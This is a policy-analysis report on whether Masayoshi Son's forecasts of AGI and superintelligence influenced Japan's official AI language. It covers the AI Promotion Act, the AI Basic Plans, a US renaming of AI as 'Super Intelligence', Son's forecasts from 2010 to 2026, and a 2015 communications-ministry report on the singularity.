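# Japan's Official Language on AI and SoftBank's Superintelligence Forecasts

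## The actors, the terms and what would count as influence

Since 2023 Masayoshi Son, the founder and chief executive of the Japanese investment company SoftBank Group, has repeatedly forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) far beyond human ability will arrive within about ten years. Over the same period Japan passed its first AI law and adopted two national AI plans, which present AI mostly as a remedy for the country's shrinking population, labor shortage and weak investment. SoftBank is one of Japan's best-known companies and Son has met several prime ministers, so officials almost certainly know about his forecasts. It is harder to tell whether the forecasts changed how officials write and talk about AI, because the same words can enter a government document from several sources.

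Only the cabinet, the ministries, other government bodies and ministers in office produce official language in the strict sense. The cabinet and the ministries adopt texts that commit the state, and a minister who answers a question in the Diet, Japan's parliament, speaks for the government. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) publishes proposals that do not bind the government. Individual politicians also give opinions in interviews and speeches, and the same person may do so as a minister one year and as an ordinary member of the Diet the next.

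### How an official AI text comes about

The central law is Act No. 53 of 2025, the Government of Japan's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025), usually called the AI Promotion Act in English. Article 18 requires the government to draw up a national AI Basic Plan. The AI Strategic Headquarters prepares the draft, and the prime minister asks the cabinet to decide on it and must then publish the result without delay. Any later change goes through the same steps.

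The prime minister chairs the headquarters, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member. The same people therefore approve a draft at the headquarters and again as the cabinet. The headquarters first met on 12 September 2025 under Shigeru Ishiba, then prime minister, as Sakamaki (2025) reported in *Japan launches debate on AI Basic Plan under new AI Act*.

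On the same day, the headquarters created two supporting bodies, a council of the relevant ministries and agencies and the Expert Panel on AI Strategy, whose outside members advise on the plan and its revisions. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Government of Japan, 2026) describes both bodies in its last chapter. The government intends to revise the plan once a year in principle, but it has moved faster. The cabinet decided the first plan on 23 December 2025. The government had an English draft of the second ready by 19 June 2026 (Government of Japan, 2026), and the English version of the finished text is dated 14 July.

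Companies can contribute to this process. Article 25 of the act lets the headquarters request documents, opinions and explanations from public bodies and, under its second paragraph, from anyone else when there is a special need. The second plan also provides for a council in which industry, academia and government work together, so that the government keeps up with technical trends. A SoftBank executive could in principle give views through either route, and a record of that would be much better evidence of influence than a shared phrase.

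The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) produces its papers outside the government. Its *AI White Paper 2.0* (May 2026) comes from a subcommittee on AI and web3 under the party's Policy Research Council. The party still strongly influences what the government does. By long custom, the LDP reviews government bills before the cabinet adopts them, starting in the Policy Research Council. Party members also move into government posts. Masaaki Taira, whose website hosts the English edition of the white paper, led the party's AI project team before becoming digital minister in October 2024.

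The white paper's table of contents includes "AI Sovereignty", vertical AI (AI for a single industry or task), physical AI (AI that acts through robots and machines) and "strategic indispensability". All four appear in the government's plan two months later. The party may have supplied the terms, the Cabinet Office may have briefed the party while working on its own draft, or both may have taken the terms from somewhere else. The dates alone are not enough to tell which happened.

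### Son and the two SoftBank companies

Son founded SoftBank in 1981 as a software distributor. Two companies now share the name. SoftBank Group, which Son runs, is an investment holding company. It bought the British chip designer Arm in 2016 and later became one of the largest investors in OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. SoftBank Corp., the group's Japanese telecoms subsidiary, has its own chief executive and has been listed on the stock market since 2018. It sells mobile and broadband service, builds data centres and develops Japanese language models.

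The forecasts of superintelligence belong to Son and SoftBank Group, and Son has a large financial stake in them. Much of what a Japanese ministry would want to discuss with "SoftBank", such as networks, computing capacity or a domestic model, concerns SoftBank Corp. A meeting about data centres between ministry officials and telecoms managers is contact with SoftBank, but it is poor evidence that anyone discussed superintelligence.

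### AGI, ASI and their Japanese names

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. The Japanese term is 汎用人工知能 (*han'yō jinkō chinō*), literally "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Japanese writers also use 汎用 to describe ordinary general-purpose tools, so the shorter form 汎用AI can mean AGI in one document and an everyday chatbot model in another. The English abbreviation "GPAI" can also be mistaken for "general-purpose AI", but in the second AI Basic Plan it refers to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international forum.

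Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, means AI far beyond human ability. In Japanese it is 人工超知能 (*jinkō chōchinō*), or simply 超知能, "superintelligence". Speakers differ on how far beyond. Son puts ASI at 10,000 times human intelligence. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who describes superintelligence as "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", and Guy Zidkia, a startup founder, who requires only that it surpass the best human minds in virtually every field. The multiples are best read as rhetoric, since nobody has a scale of intelligence that could distinguish 1,000 times from 10,000 times. The speakers share a looser idea of ASI as AI that is better than the best people at almost everything.

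Japanese law sets no threshold at either level. Article 2 of the government's act covers technology that artificially substitutes for the human abilities of cognition, inference and judgement, together with the information systems that use it. That definition covers a program that sorts invoices and would also cover an AGI. An official text can therefore apply to very advanced AI without naming it, and the absence of the term "AGI" from the law does not mean its drafters had ruled AGI out.

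### The American renaming of AI

Since the autumn of 2026 the word "superintelligence" has had another, much weaker meaning. On 29 September President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and tells federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead. According to Giella, the instruction covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory executive branch papers.

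The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever already falls under "artificial intelligence" in the United States Code, so a system needs no greater capability to qualify. The Code's term covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, which includes a film recommender. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That period ended on 28 November, and Giella's account of 6 December still gives the old statutory wording.

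American usage remains mixed. Giella found that the State Department described Pax Silica, a supply-chain initiative that Japan has joined, as its main effort on "Super Intelligence" but used "AI" four times further down the same page. Documents of this kind could bring "Super Intelligence" into Japanese official texts through a joint statement or a translated agreement.

On 28 September, ITmedia NEWS reported that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to call AI superintelligence, which it translated as 超知能 (SI) (*トランプ大統領と習主席、AIを「超知能（SI）」と呼ぶことで合意*, 2026). Japanese writers use the same word for the machines in Son's forecasts. In a Japanese sentence written before that autumn, 超知能 almost certainly refers to AI beyond human ability, but in a later one it may refer to any AI.

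On 8 October, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi declined to adopt the American term "SI", telling party representatives during questions in the lower house that for now the technology should still be called AI, according to a Kyodo report relayed by the Chinese newspaper 经济日报 in *是AI是SI，高市早苗跟特朗普“唱反调* (2026). Her reason was that "AI" had become the mainstream name, according to another Chinese summary of the Kyodo report, 界面新闻's *高市早苗表态不改用“SI”，称“AI”称呼已成为主流* (2026). Her answer is clearly official language, since she gave it as prime minister in the Diet. It also puts "SI" into the parliamentary record, but a simple word count would miss that she was rejecting the term.

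### Population and labour

The official case for AI rests on population decline, a concern much older than Son's forecasts. The opening chapter of the Government of Japan's second plan lists it first among the longstanding problems that AI should help to solve, ahead of insufficient domestic investment and stagnant wages. The chapter returns to labour shortages twice and uses them to argue for moving quickly, because a country with so many unfilled jobs stands to gain more than others from AI that can do part of the work. By contrast, the government's summary of the law, *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, gives two reasons for legislating, neither of them demographic: Japan lags in developing and using AI, and many citizens are concerned about it.

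The National Institute of Population and Social Security Research, part of the health ministry, published the official population projections in April 2023. In the medium variant, Japan's population falls from 126.15 million in 2020 to 87 million in 2070, dropping below 100 million in 2056. The working-age population, people from 15 to 64, has been falling since the mid-1990s. It is projected to shrink faster than the total, by about two-fifths, from 75.09 million to 45.35 million over the same period. It falls below 70 million in 2032, well inside the period in which Son expects superintelligence.

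The usual official measure of the labour shortage is the health ministry's ratio of job openings to applicants at public employment offices. It averaged 1.25 in 2024, or five openings for every four applicants. The ratio was 1.31 in 2023 and 1.60 in 2019, so by this measure the market was tighter before the pandemic than when the government began drafting its AI law. Still, it has stayed above one every year since 2014. The ratio leaves out hiring through private agencies and websites, and the national average does not show how severe the shortages are in care, construction and transport.

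The demographic case for AI does not depend on AGI, because software that drafts forms for a short-staffed town hall is useful without it. A civil servant who had never heard of Son could have written the plan's demographic passages. Demography is therefore the first alternative to Son's influence as an explanation for almost any favorable official statement about AI.

### Four tests of influence

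Matching wording does not by itself prove who influenced whom. Suppose a ministry publishes a paper in the spring of 2027 that promises to prepare Japan for 超知能, a word Son has used for years. The ministry may have taken the word from Son, but it may also have copied it from an American agreement in which it means ordinary AI, or been responding to the developers in California, whose leaders make similar forecasts. Son could also have picked up phrases from the government, since a company that wants public support has good reason to describe its projects in the ministries' terms.

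A search has to begin with vocabulary, checking whether an official text contains AGI, ASI, one of their Japanese names, or a date by which such systems might arrive. A date would be the most significant find, because "within ten years" is far more distinctive of Son than a general remark about rapid progress. Related language needs careful reading. For example, the second plan states that "AI creating AI" has become possible and that AI is turning into something able to make and carry out decisions for organisations. This is a strong claim about what AI can do now, but it doesn't include a human-level threshold or a forecast.

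The check has to use the Japanese originals where possible. The English version of the second plan is provisional and refers readers to the original for accuracy. Translations also differ: the word 活用 in the title of the AI Promotion Act is "utilization" in the translation of the law and "deployment" in the translation of the plan. Anyone counting English words can easily mistake a difference in translation for a change in policy.

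A term that officials used before Son did cannot have come from him, so the earliest official use matters more than the most prominent one. Official use that came after his is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because the government revises its plans only at intervals. Anything new that ministers learned between December 2025 and July 2026 could enter the AI Basic Plan only at the July revision. Those months also brought new models, cyberattacks and foreign laws, so the timing of a new phrase in July cannot show whether Son or one of these developments prompted it.

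A channel is a documented route from the forecast to the text: a hearing, an adviser's seat, a citation, or a minister who refers to Son by name. A courtesy call at the prime minister's office shows that Son had the chance to make the case. A hearing on the disputed passage, before the committee that wrote the document, comes much closer to showing influence. The strongest evidence would be a draft that changed after such a hearing. The government publishes drafts of its plans as well as the final versions, so a comparison could reveal such a change. The absence of a record is less conclusive, because much persuasion happens in private.

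The test of rival causes is the hardest to apply because it requires knowing what officials would have written since 2023 if Son had said nothing. Comparisons with other governments' documents offer partial evidence. If governments in countries with no company like SoftBank adopted the same term at about the same time, a common outside cause is more likely. If the Japanese wording closely follows an American or European document, that document is the more likely source. Son's influence would be easiest to see where Japanese officials adopted something peculiar to his forecasts, such as the 10,000-fold comparison or the ten-year horizon, that other governments had not used.

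A claim that Son changed official language fails if the language never appears, or if officials used it before he did. A documented channel makes the claim plausible. It becomes convincing only if demography and the influence of American companies and foreign governments cannot explain the same words equally well. Son's forecasts can also influence officials who decline to endorse them. If ministers begin to discuss AGI in the Diet because members keep asking about his predictions, the forecasts have affected what ministers talk about, even if every answer is that the government has no view on when AGI will come.

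## Masayoshi Son's forecasts of superintelligence, 2010 to 2026

Son first predicted in October 2023 that AGI would arrive within ten years. In the same speech he introduced ASI, which he described as 10,000 times human intelligence, and said it was twenty years away. In June 2024 he first predicted that ASI would arrive within ten years. An official Japanese text from before those speeches could still reflect Son's looser prediction that computers will overtake the human brain, which he has made in public since at least 2010.

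### Counting transistors, 2010

On 25 June 2010 Son presented shareholders with a plan for SoftBank's next thirty years. His slides, published as *SoftBank Next 30-Year Vision* (Son, 2010), compare the number of transistors on a chip with the number of cells in a brain. He gave an amoeba one brain cell, an insect a million, a chimpanzee 8 billion and a person 30 billion. He counted one transistor as one brain cell because he held that brain cells, like transistors, are either on or off. He forecast that a single chip would have more transistors than a human brain has cells in 2018, and 3 quadrillion transistors by 2040, or 100,000 for every human brain cell.

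The 2040 figure assumes million-fold growth in thirty years, or a doubling every 18 months. That is faster than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Son extended the curve for three centuries and arrived at 10⁶⁰ times the brain. *SoftBank's Next 30-Year Vision*, the prose version on SoftBank Group's website, gives both a million and 100 quintillion times the brain for a century ahead. These figures differ by a factor of 100 trillion, and only the larger one fits the 18-month doubling.

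Son's forecast that chips would reach 30 billion transistors in 2018 held up fairly well. Nvidia's largest processor of 2017 had 21 billion, and its successor in 2020 had 54 billion. But nothing in particular happened to AI when chips passed 30 billion, which suggests the count was a poor guide to intelligence. Growth has since fallen behind Son's curve. Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion transistors, about 70 times the 3 billion Son gave for 2010. Doubling every 18 months would have increased the count more than 600 times.

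In 2010 Son talked about a "brain computer", a machine that gathers its own data and works out its own algorithms. He expected that in 300 years people would take such machines for granted, live to 200 and communicate by something like telepathy. He made a bolder forecast in a Wall Street Journal interview that autumn, when, according to SiliconANGLE's *Softbank's Son on the Future of Thinking Machines* (2010), he expected machines to resemble people in perception, emotion and function in 20 or 30 years, between 2030 and 2040.

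Son now treats the 2010 plan as an early forecast of ASI. In his letter to investors, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, Son (2026) wrote that the brain computer "is precisely what is now called ASI". This overstates the resemblance, because a machine that learns from data instead of following a fixed program describes most machine learning, including plenty that existed in 2010. The plan did mention "super-intelligence", though, and Son hoped it would have feelings such as kindness and love. Similarly, in the 2026 letter he wants ASI to have wisdom as well as cognitive power.

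### An IQ of 10,000, 2017

Son gave a firmer date on 27 February 2017 at Mobile World Congress, the telecoms industry's annual conference in Barcelona. He predicted that computers would be more intelligent than people within 30 years, by 2047.

Press accounts disagree about the IQ Son predicted. Aaron Pressman of Fortune reported an IQ "equal to 1,000 times the average human", which would be a score of 100,000. But *SoftBank Predicts Big Things for ARM's Internet of Things Business* (2017), a Reuters report published by Fortune, gives an IQ of 10,000, compared with 100 for the average person. Total Telecom (2017) and Entrepreneur, which cites Bloomberg, give the same score. Son almost certainly said 10,000, which would make Pressman's multiple ten times too high.

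Even the correct figure, an IQ of 10,000, has no clear meaning. Psychologists set the IQ scale so that the average is 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. A score of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average, far beyond the range for which any test could be calibrated. IQ scores also can't be compared as ratios, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70.

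Son told the Barcelona audience that the forecast was why he had spent $32 billion on Arm and was raising the $100 billion Vision Fund, which later invested in technology companies around the world. He also predicted that Arm's technology would go into a trillion chips over 20 years and that there would be 10 billion smart robots by 2040.

### AGI and ASI acquire dates, 2023 to 2025

On 4 October 2023 Son spoke in Tokyo at SoftBank World, the group's annual event for business customers. He defined AGI as AI that surpasses people in almost every field and predicted that it would arrive within ten years. He said AGI "will surpass the total intelligence of humankind by 10 times in 10 years," according to the Associated Press report in Quartz. ASI would follow in 20 years, at 10,000 times humankind's total intelligence. This was his first timeline for AGI, according to the Reuters report on CNN.

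*Softbank's CEO says you'll end up like a mindless goldfish* (Taylor, 2023) gives an earlier date, reporting that Son insisted AI would reach ten times the intelligence of all humanity by 2030. Kita City's handout on entrepreneurs, *アントレプレナーの生き方（5）* (2024), has the longest Japanese quotations from the speech, and it quotes him as saying "within ten years", as do the two agency reports. The ten-year version is safer to use.

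Son aimed the speech at Japanese companies. He asked who in the hall knew what AGI was, saw few raised hands, and told the audience that not knowing was a bad sign. He ended by urging Japan to wake up.

He also said he thought he was the only person who expected AGI within a decade, but others did too. Taylor's article on the speech mentions Elon Musk's warning that AI could be "vastly smarter" than any human as early as 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thought developers were "very close" to machines that surpass people. Son still expected AGI much sooner than the typical researcher did. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers that autumn, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

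Junichi Miyakawa, the chief executive of SoftBank Corp., made a bolder forecast at the same event. He said that the singularity, which he defines as the point where AI surpasses human intelligence, was two years away, according to SoftBank (2023). A year later he suggested that AI might already have reached it. He then gave almost exactly the same multiples as Son, with AGI at 10 times the intelligence of humanity within a few years and ASI at 10,000 times within ten years, according to SoftBank (2024). Officials could therefore have heard the forecasts from the telecoms company's managers without meeting Son. But an explainer on the company's website, SoftBank News (2023), defined ASI without a multiple, as AI that surpasses human intelligence "for every task and problem".

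At the annual shareholders' meeting on 21 June 2024, Son brought both forecasts forward. According to Robson (2024), in *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade*, he said AGI would take three to five years and ASI ten, and that AGI was coming earlier than he had anticipated.

He had also weakened his definition of AGI. In 2023 he defined it as ten times the sum of all human intelligence. In the English reports of the 2024 meeting, it means AI one to ten times smarter than humans, and Nordot describes ASI as 10,000 times smarter than the smartest human. If intelligence could be added up across 8 billion people, the AGI of 2023 would be far more powerful than the ASI of 2024. Some of the discrepancy may come from interpretation, since Nordot relied on a live translation and an interpreter can easily drop the Japanese word for "sum". But the range of one to ten times is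 new, and its lower end is ordinary human-level AI. Son said that AGI of this kind would not require people to change how they live. ASI would be "a totally different story", as PYMNTS's *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son* reported. He expected ASI to emerge from many models interacting like the neurons of a brain.

Son repeated his ten-year forecast for ASI at SoftBank World in early October 2024, in a sentence that StartupTalky reposted. On 29 October, at the Future Investment Initiative, an investor conference in Riyadh, he gave 2035 as the year. He estimated that ASI would need 200 million chips, 400 gigawatts of power and a cumulative $9 trillion of investment.

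That comes to $45,000 and two kilowatts per chip, plausible figures for a data centre full of the best processors. Running day and night, however, the full 400 gigawatts would use about 3,500 terawatt-hours a year, roughly three and a half times as much electricity as Japan generates. Son called the investment reasonable because ASI might take over 5% of the world economy, a share he put at $9 trillion a year. He was therefore assuming a decade of strong growth, which would bring the world economy to $180 trillion from about $110 trillion in 2024.

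On 3 February 2025 in Tokyo, Son and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a joint venture to sell OpenAI's technology to Japanese companies. Son said he had recently expected AGI in two to three years and now thought it would come sooner, but he didn't give a new date.

### From forecast to ambition, 2025 and 2026

At the shareholders' meeting of 27 June 2025, Son talked mainly about SoftBank's place in the coming industry. He wanted the group to become the biggest platform provider for ASI within ten years, according to Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank aims to become top 'artificial super intelligence' platform provider* (2025), and compared this with the winner-takes-all position of today's technology platforms. He still defined ASI as 10,000 times more intelligent than humans. The ten-year timeline now applied to SoftBank's market position, which presupposes that ASI, or something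 people are willing to call ASI, will exist by about 2035.

A year later, at the meeting of 24 June 2026, Son said he would like to "pursue" ASI in his 70s, according to the translated transcript quoted in Constellation Research's *The world according to Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son*. Jiji Press's *Masayoshi Son Vows to Lead SoftBank Group for Another Decade* (2026) reports that he aims to "achieve" it, and his letter of the same day refers to "bringing ASI to life". The choice of verb matters because pursuing ASI does not imply achieving it. None of the three versions gives a year by which ASI will exist. The letter also omits his earlier 10,000-fold comparison and describes ASI only as AI that will "far surpass human intelligence".

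The new aim also gave Son a reason to stay. The life plan he had shown shareholders in 2010 called for him to hand over the business in his 60s. He was now 68 and wanted to stay another 10 or 15 years. Shareholders re-elected him to the board that day with about 86% of the vote, according to SoftBank Group's *The 46th Annual General Meeting of Shareholders* (2026).

At the same meeting Son used the government's favourite argument for AI. He said Japan was aging and had too few factory workers and too few people to take over from its farmers, and that robots with "super AI" could help. His letter also refers to "physical ASI", a superintelligent version of the physical AI in the government's second plan. Ministries had worried about labour shortages long before, so on this point Son's language had moved toward theirs.

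His estimates of economic value have grown too. In December 2025 he argued that AI would repay the trillions spent on it if it came to generate 10% of world output. ケータイ Watch's *ソフトバンクG孫会長「GDPの20％がAI関連に」、SoftBank Worldで15年後のAIビジョンを語る* (2026) reports that he said at SoftBank World on 14 July 2026 that AI-related activity would make up 20% of GDP in 15 years. The rise from his earlier figure of 5% is less dramatic than it looks, because "AI-related" covers far more than the work that an ASI would take over, and the period runs to 2041 instead of 2035.

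In Kyoto on 4 October 2026, Son warned that superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous" and that countries would have to build trust to control it, according to *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg found the remark uncharacteristic, and it was unusually strong for him, but he had already said in Barcelona in 2017 that AI would be a risk if people misused it. The other speaker in Kyoto was Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, who had come to launch a declaration. It used the new American vocabulary, in which "super intelligence" means any AI, while Son was still talking about machines beyond human ability.

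### Whether the horizon moved

The end dates of Son's forecasts matter more than the intervals, because a forecast that is always ten years away can never fail. The table therefore converts each statement into calendar years. Son turns 70 in August 2027 and 80 in August 2037.

| Statement | What Son predicted or aimed for | His interval | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2010 | Machines that resemble people in perception, emotion and function | 20 or 30 years | 2030 to 2040 |
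| February 2017 | Computers with an IQ of 10,000 | 30 years | By 2047 |
| October 2023 | AGI, ten times the sum of human intelligence | 10 years | By 2033 |
| October 2023 | ASI, 10,000 times | 20 years | By 2043 |
| June 2024 | AGI, one to ten times smarter than humans | 3 to 5 years | 2027 to 2029 |
| June 2024 | ASI, 10,000 times | 10 years | By 2034 |
| October 2024 | ASI, 10,000 times | A fixed year | By 2035 |
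| February 2025 | AGI | Less than 2 to 3 years | By about 2027 |
| June 2025 | SoftBank as the biggest ASI platform provider (an aim) | 10 years | By 2035 |
| June 2026 | Son brings about ASI (an aim) | His 70s | August 2027 to August 2037 |

Son's date for ASI moved nine years closer between October 2023 and June 2024, from 2043 to 2034. It has barely changed since. The year he gave in Riyadh is one later than the shareholders' meeting implied, but the difference is only rounding. His remarks about what he hopes to do in his 70s are consistent with the 2034 date and aren't evidence of delay, since he will be in his 70s from 2027 to 2037.

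Son's predicted dates for AGI have also moved earlier, but he changed his definition of AGI between 2023 and 2024. He probably became more optimistic about the technology, since he said its progress had surprised him, but he was probably also forecasting something easier. The period he gave in June 2024 does not begin until June 2027, so it is too early to call that forecast wrong. His February 2025 revision predicts an earlier arrival, but it will be hard to assess because it gives no date or test.

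### Where "10,000 times" comes from

In October 2023, Son used a goldfish to explain the figure of 10,000. He showed a picture of one and asked whether anyone could teach it the letters "abc". He said a goldfish has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person. He compared the gap between people and AI with ten times human intelligence to the gap between monkeys and people, and the gap at 10,000 times to the one between goldfish and people.

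The biology is about right. A person has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 10,000 times the 10 million or so in the brain of an adult zebrafish, a small relative of the goldfish. But the number of neurons doesn't measure intelligence even among animals. African elephants have about three times as many as people do, most of them in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. AI models have no biological neurons, so it isn't clear what anyone would count in 2034 to check whether the ratio had reached 10,000.

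Miyakawa came close to conceding this in 2024. Just after giving his number, he said that if AI kept improving at its current speed, "humans will no longer be capable of measuring intelligence with known methods", which would make the number impossible to confirm.

Son has applied the number 10,000 to different quantities, which also suggests that he chose it for effect. In 2017 it was an IQ score, in 2023 a multiple of all human intelligence combined, and in English reports of 2024 a multiple of the smartest person's intelligence. Japanese has a single word for ten thousand, 万 (*man*), and counts large numbers in units of it, so 10,000 is as natural a round number for a Japanese speaker as a thousand is for an English speaker. The goldfish comparison is still useful for illustrating a gap so wide that the weaker side cannot understand what the stronger side is doing, and people can debate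 that possibility without any multiple.

### The case for Son's dates

Growth in computing offers some support for the ten-year horizon. A 10,000-fold increase takes a little over 13 doublings, or about 20 years at the 18-month pace of the 2010 plan. That happens to be the interval Son gave for ASI in 2023. His 2024 forecast of ten years would require computing to double every nine months.

Chips alone do not improve that fast, but developers also buy more of them and train models for longer. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown four to five times a year since 2010. At that rate, it increases 10,000-fold in about six or seven years. If Son had forecast a 10,000-fold increase in computing power within a decade, the past trend would support his forecast, provided that someone kept paying for the growth.

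A 10,000-fold increase in computing need not produce anything like a 10,000-fold increase in ability. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error is proportional to computing power raised to the power of about −0.05, so 10,000 times the computing cuts the error by only 37%. This finding does not refute Son, because small reductions in error have brought large gains in what models can do, and better algorithms have added more.

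Progress in the models themselves is better evidence for Son's forecasts. In October 2023 he impressed his audience with a demonstration of ChatGPT recognising an image and explaining how to repair a bicycle. Less than three years later he was writing about AI agents that work day and night toward a goal, and OpenAI's products had expanded to include video, coding and cybersecurity. Son was right in 2023 that most people were underestimating the next few years, but the bicycle demonstration provides little evidence for or against the pace continuing to ASI.

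His record on other technologies is mixed. Reuters judged in 2023 that his predictions about the mobile internet had largely come true, but not those about the Internet of Things, the network of connected household and industrial devices he had promoted in Barcelona. Even when he was right about a technology, he did not always invest in it well. Kaohoon International's *SoftBank Vows to Lead 'Artificial Super Intelligence' Revolution With Aggressive Bets* recounts that SoftBank once owned about 5% of Nvidia and sold the stake in 2019, before the chipmaker became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

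### What SoftBank Group stands to gain

By October 2026 SoftBank had put $64.6 billion into OpenAI for roughly 13% of the company, according to Constantin. The last $10 billion came from the largest sale of high-yield corporate bonds on record. High-yield bonds pay more interest because investors see a greater risk of default, so SoftBank needs lenders who believe AI will earn the money back. The rise in Arm's share price since its 2023 listing has also made it easier for SoftBank to borrow.

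Son organises the group's investments around ASI. In his letter he compares them to the four corners of the board game Othello, which are decisive because an opponent can never recapture them. The corners are AI models (OpenAI), chips (Arm), data centres with their power supply, and robots. SoftBank has announced a 10-gigawatt data centre in Ohio and 5 gigawatts in France, and has agreed to buy the robotics business of the Swiss company ABB. Together, the two data centre projects come to less than 4% of the 400 gigawatts that Son said ASI would need.

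In the letter, Son also sets a target of ¥1 quadrillion for SoftBank Group's net asset value in 2042. This value, the worth of the company's holdings minus its debt, was ¥74 trillion on 23 June 2026. Reaching the target requires growth of about 18% a year for 16 years. By Son's figures, the company managed about 22% a year over the previous 16. The stock market valued SoftBank at ¥37 trillion on 23 June, half its net asset value. Son complained that the share price did not fully reflect what the company owned, and more belief in ASI would help to close that gap.

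At the June 2026 meeting, Son called talk of an AI bubble both an insult and blasphemy, according to The Standard's *Talk of a bubble is blasphemy against AI*. Earlier that month he told CNBC that the AI revolution was "probably 50x bigger" than the dot-com boom, as The Next Web (2026) reported. SoftBank is more cautious on its page about the meeting, where it classes the plans and forecasts in its webcasts as forward-looking statements, warns that results may differ materially, and disclaims any obligation to update them.

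Son nevertheless seems to believe his forecasts, and he has bet the company on them. In 2010, when SoftBank made most of its money from telecoms and had little AI to sell, he was already telling shareholders that computers would overtake the brain. In 2024, after two years in which the Vision Fund lost $27 billion and then $32 billion, he told them he was "born to realize ASI" and that his earlier investments had been a warm-up, according to *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth* (Daniel, 2024). But he would have good reason to give an early date even if he privately expected a later one, and officials who listen to him cannot tell whether the date he gives is the one he expects.

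### Outside forecasts in 2026

Son's dates for AGI are no longer unusual. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026 or in 2027, and smarter than all of humanity combined by 2030 or 2031. The second prediction is close to what Son meant by AGI in 2023, and it comes two or three years before his deadline. At the same forum, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. Son's window of 2027 to 2029 falls between Musk's first prediction and Hassabis's. Musk and Hassabis also run AI companies, so their forecasts are no more impartial than his. A ministry that expected human-level AI by about 2030 could have taken the date from any of the three, or from many others.

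Hassabis's forecast is easier to judge than Son's because it includes a probability. Hassabis gave even odds that AGI would arrive by 2030, so if it hasn't, he will have considered that outcome as likely as not. Son has said he firmly believes ASI will arrive within ten years, but he has not said how likely he thinks it is to arrive by 2035.

Many people in the industry expect AI to far exceed human ability in the 2030s. Son's forecasts of ASI still stand out mainly because he says by what multiple, which few others do.

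## Official language before and during the Hiroshima AI Process, 2015 to 2024

Japanese officials were discussing superhuman AI in print by June 2015, eight years before Son first gave a date for AGI. Over the next nine years, they wrote about AI partly as help for an ageing country short of workers and partly as a powerful technology that people might lose control of. Most of the language about control came from the communications ministry. That language appeared again in 2023 in the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 talks on advanced AI that Japan began as that year's chair.

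### The singularity at the communications ministry, 2015

Between February and June 2015, a study group at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) met five times to discuss what computers and networks might become by 2045. Its final report, MIC's *報告書 2015* (2015), has a chapter on the singularity, an idea the group took from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. The idea is that once an AI can build a system even slightly better than itself, the new system can do the same, and ability grows faster and faster. Kurzweil expected this to begin in 2045. The group asked whether AI could completely surpass human intelligence, when that might happen, and whether such an AI could reproduce itself.

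Most members thought that by 2045 AI would beat people at some things but would not match them overall, once physical and social abilities were counted. Some disagreed. Researchers might copy the workings of a brain in software, and the result might think and judge better than people do. The group thought that AI that surpasses people could be built in the longer run. It also noted that programs could already reproduce themselves to some extent.

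The condition about physical and social abilities makes the 2045 judgement much narrower than it looks. A program that reasoned, wrote and calculated as well as anyone would count as AGI in the usual sense, but it would fail the group's test if it had no body. The group was bolder in its chapter on jobs, where it expected intelligent systems to show near-human ability in a wide range of fields in about 15 years, or around 2030, and to take over parts of decision-making and creative work. It was also certain that an artificial intellect able to judge and create, possibly as well as people, would arrive in the near future, and wanted officials to make policy on that assumption. An official who predicts human-level AI for about 2030 could therefore have taken the date from the ministry's own documents.

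The singularity chapter includes a chart, adapted from Time magazine, in which one personal computer matches the intelligence of one human in 2029 and of all humanity in 2045. By then all personal computers together would have a billion times humanity's intelligence. The multiples Son gave in 2023 also compare machine intelligence with that of all humanity. A comparison with the sum of human intelligence is therefore weak evidence of Son's influence, unless it uses his figure of 10,000 times.

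The ministry's English abstract, MIC's *Report 2015* (2015), uses the term "Artificial Super-intelligence" and explains it as AI that exceeds human intelligence. The matching passage in the Japanese summary uses the plainer 人間を超える人工知能, "AI that surpasses humans". The Japanese text also states the group's belief that such AI could be built in the longer term, which the translator softened to "the view is also discussed".

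No listed member represented SoftBank, although one, the University of Tokyo AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo, joined SoftBank Group's board as an outside director in 2019. In the minutes published by MIC, a speaker who was almost certainly Matsuo was sceptical about runaway self-improvement. The speaker saw a wide gap between a computer that can do nearly everything the mind does and one that redesigns its own program, and found it hard to imagine computers building others that surpass them. The speaker was more worried that an army or a single company might control very capable AI.

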